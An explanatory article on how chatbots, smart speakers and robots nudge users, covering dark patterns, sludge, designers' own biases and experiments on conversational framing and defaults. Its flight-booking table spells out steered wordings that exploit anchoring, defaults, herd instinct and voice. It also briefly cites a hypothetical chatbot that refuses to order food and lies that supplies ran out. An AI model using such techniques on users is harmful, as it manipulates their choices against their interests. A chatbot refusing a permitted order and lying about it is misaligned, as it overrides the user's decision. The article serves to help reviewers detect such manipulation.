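# Nudging by chatbots and robots: how designers' biases and choices steer users

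## What nudging means when the interface can talk

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do without removing options or much changing their costs. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*, which drew many of its examples from cafeterias and pension plans. Conversational agents, which include chatbots, smart speakers and some robots, also present choices when they talk with people in text or speech. The questions an agent asks, the wording of its answers and the option it mentions first can all affect what people choose.

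Suppose a shopper asks a store's assistant for headphones and gives a budget. The assistant replies, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The shopper says comfort, and the assistant suggests one pair. The question comes from *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a test of shopping agents with simulated customers. Although it sounds like ordinary good service, asking about sound quality or a replaceable battery instead might have led to a different product. The assistant could also have offered four pairs. In the simulation, two customers with opposite priorities both answer "wearing comfort" and get the same recommendation, which suits only one of them, and someone who read only the conversation couldn't tell which.

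### Nudges and the freedom to decline

Choice architecture is the selection, order, wording and timing of options when someone has to choose. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, call whoever designs these features a "choice architect" and point out that the features can influence a decision whether or not people notice them. A school caterer who puts fruit at eye level is a choice architect. The position of the fruit is a nudge, because a child who wants chips can still take them. A ban or a heavy tax on chips would not be a nudge.

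Thaler and Sunstein add the condition that people must be able to avoid a nudge with little effort or expense. In a cafeteria, they can reach a little further, and with a navigation app, Thaler's example in *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), they can ignore the suggested route and take a detour. The condition is harder to check in a conversation. Asking for other headphones takes one sentence, but the shopper first has to suspect that better ones exist. An assistant can also violate the condition outright. CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2022), an opinion by the French national committee for digital ethics, considers a chatbot that refuses to order fast food for someone who has exercised too little, and raises the question of whether it may lie that supplies have run out. Under the 2008 definition, that lie would not be a nudge, because it takes the option away.

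The book's wider programme is called libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because the choice architect tries to make people better off, as judged by themselves, and libertarian because they stay free to decline. Borenstein and Arkin explain in *Robotic Nudges*, an essay on companion robots, that Thaler and Sunstein regard this as a weak form of paternalism. A law that makes every motorcyclist wear a helmet is an example of the strong form.

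Some critics would rather nobody tried to influence choices, but Thaler replies in *Master Class 2008* (2008) that "there is no way of avoiding meddling." A caterer has to put some dish first on the counter, and an assistant that helps people choose headphones has to open with some question. Thaler is right that a designer cannot become neutral by doing nothing, but this does not mean that any particular order or question serves the person choosing. The caterer could, for example, put first whichever dish earns the most.

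Scholars disagree about whether a nudge has to be benevolent to count as one. Tor (2026), in *A Better Nudge Definition for Behavioral Public Policy*, observes that much of the literature, including Thaler and Sunstein, has strayed from the 2008 definition. Tor proposes to drop the link with libertarian paternalism and define nudges as interventions that work primarily through behavioural processes, whatever their goal and whether or not they meet any moral standard. This definition is more useful for judging a chatbot, because a reviewer can first establish that a nudge is present and then argue about whether it is a good one.

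### Biases, sludge and dark patterns

Many nudges work because human judgement errs in predictable ways. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023) defines a consumer bias as a systematic, rather than random, departure from a benchmark, usually the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory. This pattern makes choices predictable, whereas a designer could do little with random errors. For instance, many people keep the ringtone that came with their phone. This is a harmless case of status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the present or preselected option.

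A less harmless case comes from online gambling sites, which let customers cap their own deposits. Some sites offered a menu of suggested caps that went as high as £100,000 a month. *What is sludge?* (Newall, 2022) reports that when the Behavioural Insights Team, originally a British government unit, replaced the menu with an empty box, the average cap that gamblers set fell by 40%. The reason is probably anchoring, the tendency for people's choices to be pulled towards a number they have just seen. The menu moved gamblers towards higher caps even though they were free to choose low ones.

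Thaler uses "sludge" to mean "nudging for evil." A common example is a subscription that people can start online but can cancel only by phone or letter. Sunstein uses the word more narrowly, for friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want, and he accepts that some friction helps people, for example by slowing an impulsive act. Newall objects that this definition leaves out harmful designs that involve no friction, such as the deposit menu. He argues that "sludge" should mirror "nudge" and cover any technique that leaves people worse off by their own judgment. *Sludge and transaction costs* (2021) reserves "sludge" for designs that make good decisions harder and uses "dark nudging" for those that make bad decisions easier. A reviewer of a chatbot needs to look for both. If the chatbot responds to a cancellation request with one question after another, that is sludge under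 any of these definitions.

Harry Brignull coined the interface design term "dark pattern" in 2010 (*Dark Patterns at Scale*, 2019). He defined dark patterns as "tricks used in websites and apps" that make users do things they did not mean to (quoted in *Dark patterns in e-commerce*, 2022). A typical example is a pre-ticked box that signs a new customer up for a mailing list. The box is a default, the same device that enrols employees in a pension plan.

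Calling a design a trick implies that someone meant to deceive users. More recent definitions don't require intent. *Dark Haptics* (2025) cites one by Gray and colleagues that covers design choices that impair autonomous and informed choice "regardless of the designer's intent". This change matters for software that learns, because it may produce a pattern that nobody intended.

### Two meanings of "designers' biases"

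The phrase "designers' cognitive biases" can refer to users' biases that designers make use of. With the deposit menu, for example, gamblers are the ones who anchor, and the site profits from it. The phrase can also refer to the designers' own errors of judgement, which end up in the product unintentionally. A team that cares about comfort may write a question about comfort and never notice that it left out durability.

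"Designer" here means anyone who decides what the agent says, observes or is rewarded for, including product managers, prompt writers and the people who label training data. According to CNPEN, developers are often unaware of the ethical tensions a chatbot will create in use, either because nobody could foresee them or because the developers experimented too little at the design stage. Its opinion also warns that even an agent's default name and voice can carry a gender bias to every user who keeps them.

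A single sentence from an agent can involve both a user's bias and a designer's error. An insurance chatbot might say, "I've put you on the standard plan, is that all right?" The preselection works through the customer's status quo bias, while the choice of which plan is "standard" rests on a designer's assumption about what customers need, which may be wrong. Researchers can test whether a design relies on users' biases by changing it and watching what users do, as the Behavioural Insights Team did. A designer's error needs a different check because it may not show up in users' behaviour if they never saw the option the designer overlooked.

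*An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023) distinguishes ordinary digital nudges, which designers deliberately build into an interface, from those that arise as a machine learning system adapts to its users to meet a goal, often in ways that are hard to predict. Such a system can come to rely on anchoring or status quo bias without anyone choosing to exploit either. The designers still chose the goal, and they may have misjudged that choice.

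### What conversation adds to a fixed screen

A printed menu is the same for everyone. A website can personalise its pages, but a conversational agent composes each message after reading the user's last reply, so the choice architecture changes from turn to turn. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) starts from the premise that a complex dialogue imposes a mental load that influences later decisions. If so, the same recommendation may have a different effect at the end of a long exchange than at the beginning, and a reviewer who reads only the recommendation will not see why.

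The agent also sounds like an adviser. Shoppers know that a supermarket shelf belongs to the supermarket, but an assistant that says "I am here to help you" draws on what people already know about human professions and their responsibilities, as CNPEN notes. Yet Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman point out in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (2018) that such software is generally not neutral about what its users choose.

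Alternatives are also harder to see, because a spoken answer names only one or two products, while a shelf displays rivals side by side. Some evidence of how closely people follow such answers comes from *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), which linked consumer panel members' conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants to their later visits to twenty large online retailers. On 44% of the days when a shopper opened a product page at the store the assistant had named, at least one page showed a product from the assistant's answer. When the researchers compared the same visits with a similar answer that someone else had received, the figure was 1.5%.

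Only about 2 in 100 answers that named a specific product were followed by a visit to its page within a day, though the rate in earlier weeks had been 0.02 in 100. Shoppers who did go to the store kept browsing and looked at two or more products slightly more often than usual, so the answer had not settled their choice. Whether the assistant named one product or several made no detectable difference to these visits. The study is observational, its authors work for a vendor, Scrunch AI, and some shoppers may have had the product in mind before they asked. It also records visits, not purchases. Because it compares people who got an answer with the same people in other weeks, or with the answers others got, it cannot show that a conversation steers people more strongly than a web page with the same product at the top.

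People readily treat a talking machine as a social partner. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, written at MIT in 1966, played a psychotherapist by repeating users' phrases back to them. The "ELIZA effect" now means unconsciously equating a conversation with a computer to one between humans. Telling people that they are talking to a machine only partly helps, since some, CNPEN observes, become emotionally involved even when they know this. Children may be especially open to such influence. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with a money-sharing game in which artificial partners swayed children more than human partners did.

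### Where the idea came from

Researchers were studying how computers persuade people before the word "nudge" took on its present sense. In 1996 the psychologist B. J. Fogg coined "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies", and in 2003 he published *Persuasive Technology*, a book about interactive products designed to change attitudes or behaviour. His subject was wider than nudging, since a program can also persuade by argument or reward.

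Borenstein and Arkin, an ethicist and a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, applied Thaler and Sunstein's concept of nudging to companion robots. They asked whether it is ethical to build a robot that nudges its owner, particularly toward treating other people better. Unlike an app, a robot shares a room with its user and can cross its arms or tap someone on the shoulder. Its designer can also control its behaviour more precisely than one person can control another's. They leave the moral question open and expressly exclude agents without a body, such as chatbots.

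Research in France also covered agents without bodies. The computer scientist Laurence Devillers and her colleagues at the LIMSI laboratory joined economists from RITM, a laboratory near Paris, in a project called "Bad Nudge-Bad Robot?". Its statement of purpose, in RITM's *Bad Nudge-Bad Robot ?*, describes agents like Google Home as "neither regulated nor evaluated and very obscure". The French National Research Agency awarded €595,084 to a related project under Devillers to study how such devices influence individuals, according to RITM's *HUman-MAchine Affective INteraction & Ethics*. *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans* (2024), by Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers, describes how the group later recorded people talking with a robot, a smart speaker and another human.

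### From what the agent observes to what the user does

Burr and colleagues offer a model that ties these pieces together. They consider software whose reward depends on what a person does, for instance on whether that person clicks, buys or exercises. The software picks an action, such as a recommendation. The user responds, and the response does two jobs at once: it reveals something about the user, and it settles how much the action was worth to the software. Then the cycle repeats, and the software learns from it. In the simplest version, the software picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility in the current situation *s*:

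EU(*a*, *s*) = Σ P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) × U(*a*, *s′*)

The sum runs over every situation *s′* that might follow. P is the software's estimate of how likely each situation is, and U is the value it assigns to each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant scores one point per sale, and that 30 shoppers in 100 buy when it suggests one pair of headphones and 20 in 100 when it suggests another. It will suggest the first pair. The sum does not include which pair the shopper would enjoy more unless a designer added it. The designer selects U and keeps it fixed. P can come from the designer, from trials that show different versions to different users, or from the software's own learning. Users' biases enter through P. If people tend to accept whatever comes first, the estimates will reflect that, even if nobody wrote status quo bias into the code.

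The model is an idealisation. A chatbot that follows a fixed script does not learn by itself, but its makers learn when they compare two scripts and keep the one that sells more. Whether the agent or its makers do the learning, a reviewer can examine the same things in turn: what the agent observes, what it is rewarded for, what it says and what the user then does. In the headphones example, the agent observes a budget, the word "comfort" and perhaps a purchase history. Its reward may be a sale, a good rating or something only the operator knows. It asks one question and makes one suggestion, and the shopper then buys, asks for more or leaves.

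The last step is easy to miss when the assistant and the store belong to different companies. Iannelli and Ai found that 89% of store visits after a recommendation carried no sign of the assistant's link, and that more than half followed a web search. In those search cases, the store's records show a customer who arrived through a search engine, and someone who began a review with those records would never find the conversation with the assistant.

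## Listing the points where a conversation can steer a choice

A reviewer who has the conversation can start by finding the turn where the agent presents options to the user. Stephen Pilli and Vivek Nallur of University College Dublin call this setting a "conversational choice environment". In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, they divide it into the decision scenario, a situation with a finite list of alternatives, and the prior discourse, the dialogue that leads up to it.

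In their notation, each utterance is a *u* labelled with its place in the dialogue and its speaker, *sys* for the system or *usr* for the user. The agent presents the alternatives at turn *t*, and the user answers at turn *t* + 1. The prior discourse runs from turn *t* − *k* to turn *t* − 1, so *k* is the number of turns the reviewer looks back. Suppose a booking agent and a traveller exchange greetings in turns 1 and 2, discuss dates, budget and luggage in turns 3 to 8 as the agent asks and the traveller answers, and then the agent lists some flights at turn 9. Here *t* is 9 and *k* is 6.

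Most real bookings contain several such turns, since the traveller also chooses a seat, a bag and perhaps insurance. The reviewer can mark each one as a separate *t* and repeat the same steps. At turn *t*, the reviewer writes the plainest line that would let the traveller make the same choice and compares it with what the agent said. The plain line is only a point of comparison, since it influences the choice too. At turn *t* + 1, the reviewer checks how much effort a refusal would have taken. The reviewer then reads back from turn *t* − 1 to see how much the traveller had to keep in mind and what the agent had asked, since the agent's questions limit which options can come up.

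### Nine points in a flight booking

In an invented example, a traveller who wants to fly from Dublin to Lisbon on a Friday can choose between direct flights at 07:10 for €140 and 11:30 for €165, or a flight with a stop at 15:20 for €95. The booking service earns most on the 11:30 flight. Each row of the table pairs a neutral line with one that steers the traveller towards that flight or, in the last row, towards staying in the chat.

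| Point | Bias it relies on | Neutral version | Steered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | Status quo bias, here as reluctance to search further | "Three flights fit: 07:10 direct for €140, 11:30 direct for €165, and 15:20 with one stop for €95." | "I found a flight that fits: 11:30 direct for €165." |
| Order | Status quo bias, and use of the first option as a reference | "From cheapest to dearest: the 15:20, the 07:10 and the 11:30." | "You could take the 11:30, the 07:10 or the 15:20." |
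| Default | Status quo bias | "Which of the three shall I book?" | "I've reserved the 11:30 for you. Shall I go on to payment?" |
| Framing | Framing effect | "The 11:30 is on time on 80 days in 100, the 07:10 on 85." | "The 11:30 is on time on 80 days in 100. The 07:10 is late on 15." |
| Anchor | Anchoring | "The 11:30 costs €165." | "Fares on this route reach €420. The 11:30 costs €165." |
| What others do | Herd instinct, the tendency to copy other people | "Would you like the 11:30?" | "Most people flying to Lisbon choose the 11:30. Would you like it?" |
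| Emotional appeal | Affect heuristic, the tendency to decide by a first feeling | "For the 07:10 you would need to reach the airport by 05:10." | "Do you really want to start your holiday exhausted?" |
| Voice and pace | Trust in a speaker who sounds credible | "The 11:30 costs €165 and the 07:10 costs €140", in one even voice | The same words, with the 11:30 in an assured voice and the 07:10 in a hesitant one |
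| Closing line | Ovsiankina effect, the urge to finish what one has begun | "Your flight is booked. Goodbye." | "Your flight is booked. There's one thing about Lisbon airport that visitors learn too late." |

The transcript doesn't show which options an agent left out. "I found a flight that fits" is true, but a reviewer needs the log of search results to discover that two others fitted as well. An agent can also steer by adding an option. *23 Ways to Nudge* (Caraban, Karapanos and colleagues, 2019), a review of nudges in research on human-computer interaction, illustrates this decoy effect with a snack-ordering website that showed a small withered apple beside a big shiny one to make the shiny one more attractive. In the booking, an 11:40 flight for €210 could make the 11:30 more attractive in the same way. A reviewer can check for decoys by looking for an option that is worse than its neighbour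 in every respect.

Order is hard to judge from one conversation. The 11:30 flight may top a single list by chance, but chance is a poor explanation if the most profitable flight comes first in fifty lists, whatever its price or departure time. It also matters whether the agent states its rule, such as "from cheapest to dearest", because a traveller can then check it. The effect of order varies. In one retail experiment in the review, shoppers who saw the best products first took the first one as their reference and gave more weight to quality, while those who saw the list in reverse gave more weight to price. In an experiment with wireless networks, placing the secure ones at the top had an effect only when combined with colour codes.

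The verb often reveals a default. When a system says "I've reserved the 11:30", it reports an act that the traveller never requested, and a hurried "yes" completes it. The reviewer can count how many turns it takes to accept and how many to refuse. A default may also leave people's habits unchanged. Caraban and colleagues cite a study in which making double-sided printing the default cut paper use by 15%. The effect persisted after six months but quickly disappeared when people got new printers that defaulted to single-sided printing.

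Both halves of the steered framing line are true. The 11:30 flight is less punctual but sounds better because the agent counts its good days and the other flight's bad days. A reviewer can catch this by checking whether the agent describes rival options with the same measure. Pilli (2023), in *Exploring Conversational Agents as an Effective Tool for Measuring Cognitive Biases*, tested a looser kind of framing with a trip-planning chatbot that asked people to choose between pairs of cities, hotels and restaurants over ten turns. In one pair, the chatbot told everyone that a trip to Brussels would cause higher carbon emissions than a trip to Malaga. It also told 100 people the area of each city, but for another 100 it replaced the area of Brussels with praise for its "spectacular natural views".

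The two groups' choices differed significantly, but the effect of the wording was small (0.109). A test of loss aversion in the same chatbot produced a somewhat larger effect (0.205). The experiment counts choosing the higher-emission trip as a sign of framing bias, which is debatable because someone who cares about scenery has learned something relevant from the praise. A reviewer faces the same difficulty with any warm adjective, since it may change only the tone or may add a claim that someone should check.

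An anchor is often a number that matches none of the options. No flight on the traveller's list costs €420, so the figure mainly makes €165 look low, much as the gambling sites' menus made high deposit caps look normal. The reviewer can list every number at turn *t* and check whether it matches an option. Earlier turns need the same check, because a question such as "Is your budget under €400?" can set an anchor before any flight appears.

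Claims about what other people do need evidence. "Most people flying to Lisbon" may mean most customers of this service, and the agent always offered them the 11:30 flight first. In a mobile messaging study, people disclosed more after reading that 98% of other participants had fully answered the question, but such claims can also backfire. Caraban and colleagues mention households that used more energy after learning that their consumption was below average.

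The other participants in a chat may be software. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a conformity experiment in which users see another AI being persuaded. The experiment involved 480 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, with 120 in each condition. A "Persuader Agent" argued its case over five turns. In a transcript, this kind of appeal appears as a third speaker who comes to agree with the agent.

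Emotional appeals are easy to spot when the agent brings up a feeling that the user never mentioned. The steered line in the table omits the one useful fact, the time at the airport, and describes only misery. Designers have used the same heuristic for causes that many people would support. One energy monitor in the review is shaped like a caterpillar that breathes gently while consumption is low and twists as if in pain when someone leaves a device on standby. Warnings such as "only two seats left" also play on emotion, through the fear of missing out. They may be true and useful, so the reviewer has to compare them with the number of seats available at that moment.

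Any agent that speaks needs to be recorded, because a written transcript doesn't capture voice or pace. Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva reported in 2024 that high-fidelity synthetic voices could influence people's decisions, apparently because listeners found them more credible. Zhang, Chen and colleagues followed this up in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025), varying the authority, friendliness, emotion, urgency and hesitation of female synthetic voices in Mandarin. When an authoritative voice promoted an option, the share of people who selected it rose from 22.7% to 77.3% in a question-answering task meant to make them accept false information, and from 2.9% to 61.7% in a shopping task.

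These effects are very large, but they come from only 36 participants. The 2,027.6% increase in shopping is also so high largely because the starting point was low. Moderate intensity often worked best for friendly or emotional voices, while exaggerated urgency could provoke resistance. Participants often failed to notice the manipulation, so asking users whether a voice influenced them is a poor test.

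The closing line is the easiest of the nine to overlook, because it comes after the choice. In *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, Yamamoto (2024) borrowed the cliffhanger from television. In August 2023, 300 people in Japan each used one of four gpt-3.5-turbo chatbots to form opinions on debate topics such as a carbon tax or a charge for ambulances. The plain chatbot only answered questions. The "expositive" one also gave short summaries of a supporter's and an opponent's view. The "suggestive" one also mentioned that supporters and opponents existed, without giving their views, and the fourth did the same but added links for asking about them.

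People with the suggestive chatbot asked more questions and spent longer on the task than people with the plain or expositive one. They also tended to write longer opinions and cover more perspectives than the plain chatbot's users did. The summaries made little difference to people's effort. Yamamoto used the open ending to make people think harder, but the same device can keep someone in a chat they were ready to leave, as some companion apps' replies to goodbyes do. A reviewer should therefore check what the hint leads to, since the traveller who asks about Lisbon airport may get a useful warning or an offer for a private transfer.

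### Sorting nudges by thinking and visibility

Most of these techniques are older than today's chatbots. Caraban and colleagues analysed 71 articles published from 2008 to 2017 in leading human-computer interaction outlets. They found 74 examples of nudges and sorted them into 23 mechanisms and six categories. They also linked the mechanisms to 15 biases and heuristics.

| Category | How it works | Mechanisms |
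|---|---|---|
| Facilitate | Makes a course of action easier | Defaults, opt-out policies, positioning, hiding, suggesting alternatives |
| Confront | Raises doubt about an action | Pauses, reminders of consequences, friction, multiple viewpoints |
| Deceive | Changes how options or experiences appear | Inferior alternatives, biased memories, placebos, deceptive visualizations |
| Social influence | Uses the wish to conform | Reciprocity, public commitment, visibility of one's actions, comparison with others |
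| Fear | Evokes loss or uncertainty | Scarcity, making distant outcomes feel close |
| Reinforce | Keeps a behaviour in mind | Timely prompts, ambient feedback, empathy, subliminal priming |

The review also classifies nudges on two axes taken from the researchers Hansen and Jespersen. One axis separates nudges that work on fast, effortless automatic thinking from those that prompt reflection. The other separates transparent nudges, whose intention and means the user can perceive, from hidden ones. Of the 74 examples, 39 (52%) were reflective and transparent, like the words "look right" on a London street. Another 19 (26%) were automatic but transparent, such as twinkling lights that led people to the stairs. The remaining 16 (22%) were automatic and hidden, a combination that Caraban and colleagues describe as manipulating behaviour.

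These proportions may not hold for commercial agents, because the review covered research prototypes and excluded articles about techniques in commercial products, whose makers may have less reason to be open. The review also has no separate entry for voice, probably because most of the sample was web applications, physical prototypes and phone apps.

Defaults show why it is better to classify each line the agent says than the general mechanism. The review gives a changed default as an example of a transparent nudge, but it also warns that people may not notice when an opt-out policy enrols them. One vaccination programme gave people appointments without asking, and 61% cancelled, so many had noticed. In the booking, "I've reserved the 11:30 for you" at least makes the default visible, whereas it would be hidden if the agent said nothing and the flight appeared on the payment page.

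Identifying a nudge doesn't show that it works. About two thirds of the nudges in the review (49 of 74) had a significant effect, and their success depended more on how designers implemented them in a given setting than on the mechanism. Nudges tended to fail with people who had strong preferences or fixed habits. The median study had 64 users, and the evidence is mostly short-term, with only 18 studies lasting longer than a day.

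### What a demanding dialogue does to the next choice

Pilli and Nallur asked whether the conversation before turn *t* changes how strongly a nudge works at that turn. For their 2025 experiment, they recruited 756 people online and used three problems from a 1988 study of status quo bias by the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser. In one, people chose whether to split a road-safety budget 60/40 or 50/50 between cars and highways. In another, they chose between a moderate-risk and a high-risk investment, and in the last, between two college teaching jobs. Some participants saw two new options. For others, the chatbot described one option as the current budget, an inherited investment or their present job.

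Before the choice, the chatbot held either an easy or a demanding conversation on an unrelated subject. In the easy one, it asked yes/no questions, such as whether the participant liked pop music. In one version of the demanding one, it described four homes. The first had three bedrooms, 2,000 square feet and a four-star rating, and the chatbot described each of the others by comparison with earlier ones. The fourth, for example, had as many bedrooms as the second, the size of the third and one star less than the first, which meant six bedrooms, 1,000 square feet and three stars. Participants had to say which homes they preferred and why, and then remember the details of the fourth. The chatbot then changed the subject and presented the choice.

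After the easy conversation, 10% of participants chose the 60/40 budget when 50/50 was the current split, and 39% chose it when 60/40 was current. After the demanding conversation, the figures were 17% and 54%. The other two problems showed no significant bias. About three quarters of participants chose the moderate-risk investment after an easy conversation, whichever investment they had inherited.

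The budget result is too uncertain to support the claim that mental load strengthens status quo bias, though Pilli and Nallur took it as some evidence for this. They measured the bias with Cohen's *h*, which expresses the difference between two percentages. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With about 40 people in each group, the bias rose only from 0.72 to 0.80, and the plausible range for each figure was more than one point wide.

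The larger study, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), came a year later and had 1,648 participants. Of these, 1,100 received the three status quo problems and 548 received three framing problems. In one framing problem, a transport officer had to rescue 100 people from a tunnel and could either save 25 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. The chatbot described the results either as lives saved or as deaths. Another problem gave the distance to two restaurants in miles or in minutes. The last asked people to choose between a car and public transport, with or without a note about carbon emissions. The table gives the size of each bias as Cohen's *h*.

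| Problem | Bias | After an easy dialogue | After a demanding dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel rescue | Framing | 0.21 (not significant) | 0.73 |
| Restaurants | Framing | 0.29 (not significant) | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Car or public transport | Framing | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.57 |
| Safety budget | Status quo | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Investment | Status quo | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
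| Teaching jobs | Status quo | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The demanding dialogue significantly strengthened the framing effect in the rescue and transport problems, but had no significant effect in the restaurant problem or any of the status quo problems. Participants did find it harder. In the status quo groups, they took 28 seconds on average to reply instead of 15, and they reported much higher mental demand. A common explanation for the stronger framing effect is that tired or busy people rely more on intuition and are less likely to notice how the wording influences them. Pilli and Nallur suspect that mental load did not change status quo bias because a choice between two options was too simple, but they call this speculative.

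*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, a companion paper on the same 1,100 people, gives the plain percentages. After an easy dialogue, making 60/40 the current budget raised its share from 14% to 51%, and making the more prestigious college the present employer raised its share from 53% to 70%. The paper rejects the hypothesis that load strengthens status quo bias. This result deserves more weight than the hint from 2025 because the sample is larger. However, the two status quo studies may not be independent, because they cite the same preregistration (the public plan researchers file before an experiment) and may share some participants.

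The transport result also needs some caution. The emissions note gave people a new reason to take the bus or train, rather than just rewording the same facts. It also contained an arithmetic error. According to the note, switching to public transport saves around 9 kg of carbon dioxide a day, "or more than 21,700 kg per year", but 9 kg a day is less than 3,300 kg a year. The rescue problem is cleaner evidence because its two versions describe identical outcomes.

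The choices in these experiments were hypothetical, and the experiments used a memory test, which few booking agents would give their customers. Still, a traveller who has just compared three fares with different luggage rules and connections may be under a similar mental load, so a reviewer has good reason to check framing especially carefully after such comparisons. Defaults need checking throughout the conversation, because in these experiments they worked just as well after a few easy questions. Pilli and Nallur warn against applying the results to other biases, such as anchoring, without further tests.

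### Can a model tell who will give way?

If software could predict an individual's choice from the conversation so far, an operator could steer only the people most likely to respond. Pilli and Nallur tested part of this idea by giving language models each participant's age, sex and other background details, along with the transcript up to the decision, and asking the models to answer as that person would.

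With all this information, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 76% of the investment choices and 72% of the budget choices. It reached 63% on transport, 60% on the rescue, 53% on the teaching jobs and 48% on the restaurants. Each problem had two options, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

Even the better scores are weak evidence that the model could predict individual choices. About three quarters of participants chose the moderate-risk investment, so a program that gave this answer for everyone would score about as well as GPT-4.1 did. In one transport group, adding the transcript raised the model's accuracy from 43% to 86%, but the model reached 86% by predicting the car for all 44 people, 38 of whom had chosen it. When the researchers replaced the participants' replies with random text, accuracy barely changed, so the model was evidently using the structure of the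 dialogue and very little of what each person had said.

The models were better at reproducing the biases of whole groups, though they also showed biases that people did not. The six problems and two kinds of dialogue gave 12 cases in which a bias could be present or absent. GPT-4.1 matched the human result in nine of them when told only that it was a participant in a study. When told to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases, it matched seven, because it showed bias in almost every case. The newer GPT-5 matched only four with the minimal instruction. Both models are more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

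Pilli and Nallur warn that someone could use such predictions maliciously, and that a transcript and basic demographic details might be enough to infer who is susceptible to a bias. Their results do not yet show this for individuals, because the models predicted what people would choose, not whether another wording would have changed their choice. The results better fit a simpler risk, that an operator could learn which kind of dialogue makes a frame work on most people and then use that dialogue with everyone.

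## Checking for the designers' own biases

A transcript can reveal a chatbot's default, but not what the designer believed when choosing it. Suppose a bank builds a chatbot for managing money. Its designer thinks most people would like to save more, so the chatbot opens every conversation with "How much would you like to put into savings this month?" A woman who came to ask about paying off her overdraft types "€50", and the bank records her as someone who wanted to save.

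The designer's belief led to the question, which the software repeats to every customer. Customers can only answer with an amount, so their answers seem to confirm the belief. The same can happen when a designer decides which emotions an agent should recognise, which preferences it should ask about or which metric it should raise.

### Wanting for others what one wants oneself

People tend to overestimate how many others choose as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. If the bank's designer is a keen saver, they may offer customers three savings plans and forget that some would rather keep their money at hand.

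Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested how people set choices for others. In the summer of 2018, they asked 303 people in Cologne to act as choice architects for participants in a later session. The architects saw menus of three options, each paying one sum that day and another in six months. One menu offered nothing now and €15 later, €3 now and €10 later, or €5 now and €1 later. The architects could remove options from the other person's menu but had to leave at least one. They could also advise against an option without removing it, and their own pay did not depend on what they allowed.

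Across four such menus, architects removed the option that paid the most immediately 33% of the time and the option that paid nothing immediately 5% of the time. About 38% of architects never removed anything. In 65% of the cases where they restricted a menu, they thought the other person was better off with the smaller one.

An architect might be strict because she regrets her own impatience and wants to protect others from the same mistake, or because she is patient and holds others to her own standard. To tell these apart, the researchers had measured the architects' patience online a few days earlier, with a different set of choices. Patient architects were stricter. Among those who intervened at least once, the most patient let others take about €1 less now than the least patient did, out of a largest possible difference of €5.

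The architects' guesses about other people were biased in the same direction. The least patient architects expected unrestricted participants to take about €1.30 more now than the most patient architects expected, even though accurate guesses could earn them money. As a result, many patient architects restricted more people than they realised. Among those who removed options, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter. Most architects overestimated the number, but Ambuehl and colleagues treat this with caution because people's guesses about such proportions tend to be too close to an even split.

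The experiment tested restrictions, not nudges, so it is better evidence about a chatbot that leaves options out than about one that only mentions an option first. The participants were students and the sums were small, but the pattern also appeared in their opinions on real policies. For example, smokers were less likely to support a higher tobacco tax in Switzerland, where they would not have to pay it.

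Designers may also expect users to agree with them after some thought. In *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), an experiment on waiting periods, choice architects believed that the average person would take less risk if given time to think. They thought this would bring the person's choice closer to what they considered ideal. A designer who adds "Take a moment to think it over" to a chatbot may be making the same assumption.

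### Looking for evidence that agrees

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. If the bank's team believes customers like the savings question, it might check by reading the conversations of people who set up a savings plan, many of which end with "thanks". This would miss the customers who closed the chat without comment when they saw the question. A follow-up survey that asks "What did you like about your savings plan?" would repeat the error, because it leaves out people without a plan and asks only for positive answers.

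Designers should be checked for confirmation bias because it is common in people generally. Ambuehl and colleagues found that choice architects kept projecting their own choices onto others after learning what people had actually chosen. This is a failure to use evidence, which is different from searching for it selectively, and the study did not test how architects search. Confirmation bias could still plausibly distort the testing of chatbots, and a reviewer can look for signs of it by asking which conversations the team left out.

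### Overlooking the force of a default

A designer can also underestimate how strongly a preselected option affects people. Suppose the bank's chatbot tells customers, "I'll move €50 into savings on the first of each month. Let me know if you'd like another amount." A programmer entered 50 as a placeholder during testing, and nobody reconsidered it. Thousands of customers may now save €50 a month because of it.

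Some experiments suggest that people are bad at using defaults to influence others, even when they try. In *Default neglect in attempts at social influence* (2017), Zlatev, Daniels and colleagues gave each participant a target option and asked them to get another person to choose it by deciding which of two options to present as the default. The participants included managers, students of law, business and medicine, and other American adults. Across 11 samples with 2,844 people, only 50.8% made the target the default, about as many as would have done so by chance. Practice and feedback did not solve the problem.

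McKenzie, Leong and Sher (2020), in *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence*, argue that the tasks were confusing. In one, participants played the head of a company who wanted a new employee to take either a job with higher pay or one with more holiday. They chose between two pieces of advice. Each told the employee to imagine already having one of the jobs, then described the advantage and drawback of switching to the other. Each default therefore came with its own framing, so someone who focused on the framing might choose the "wrong" default.

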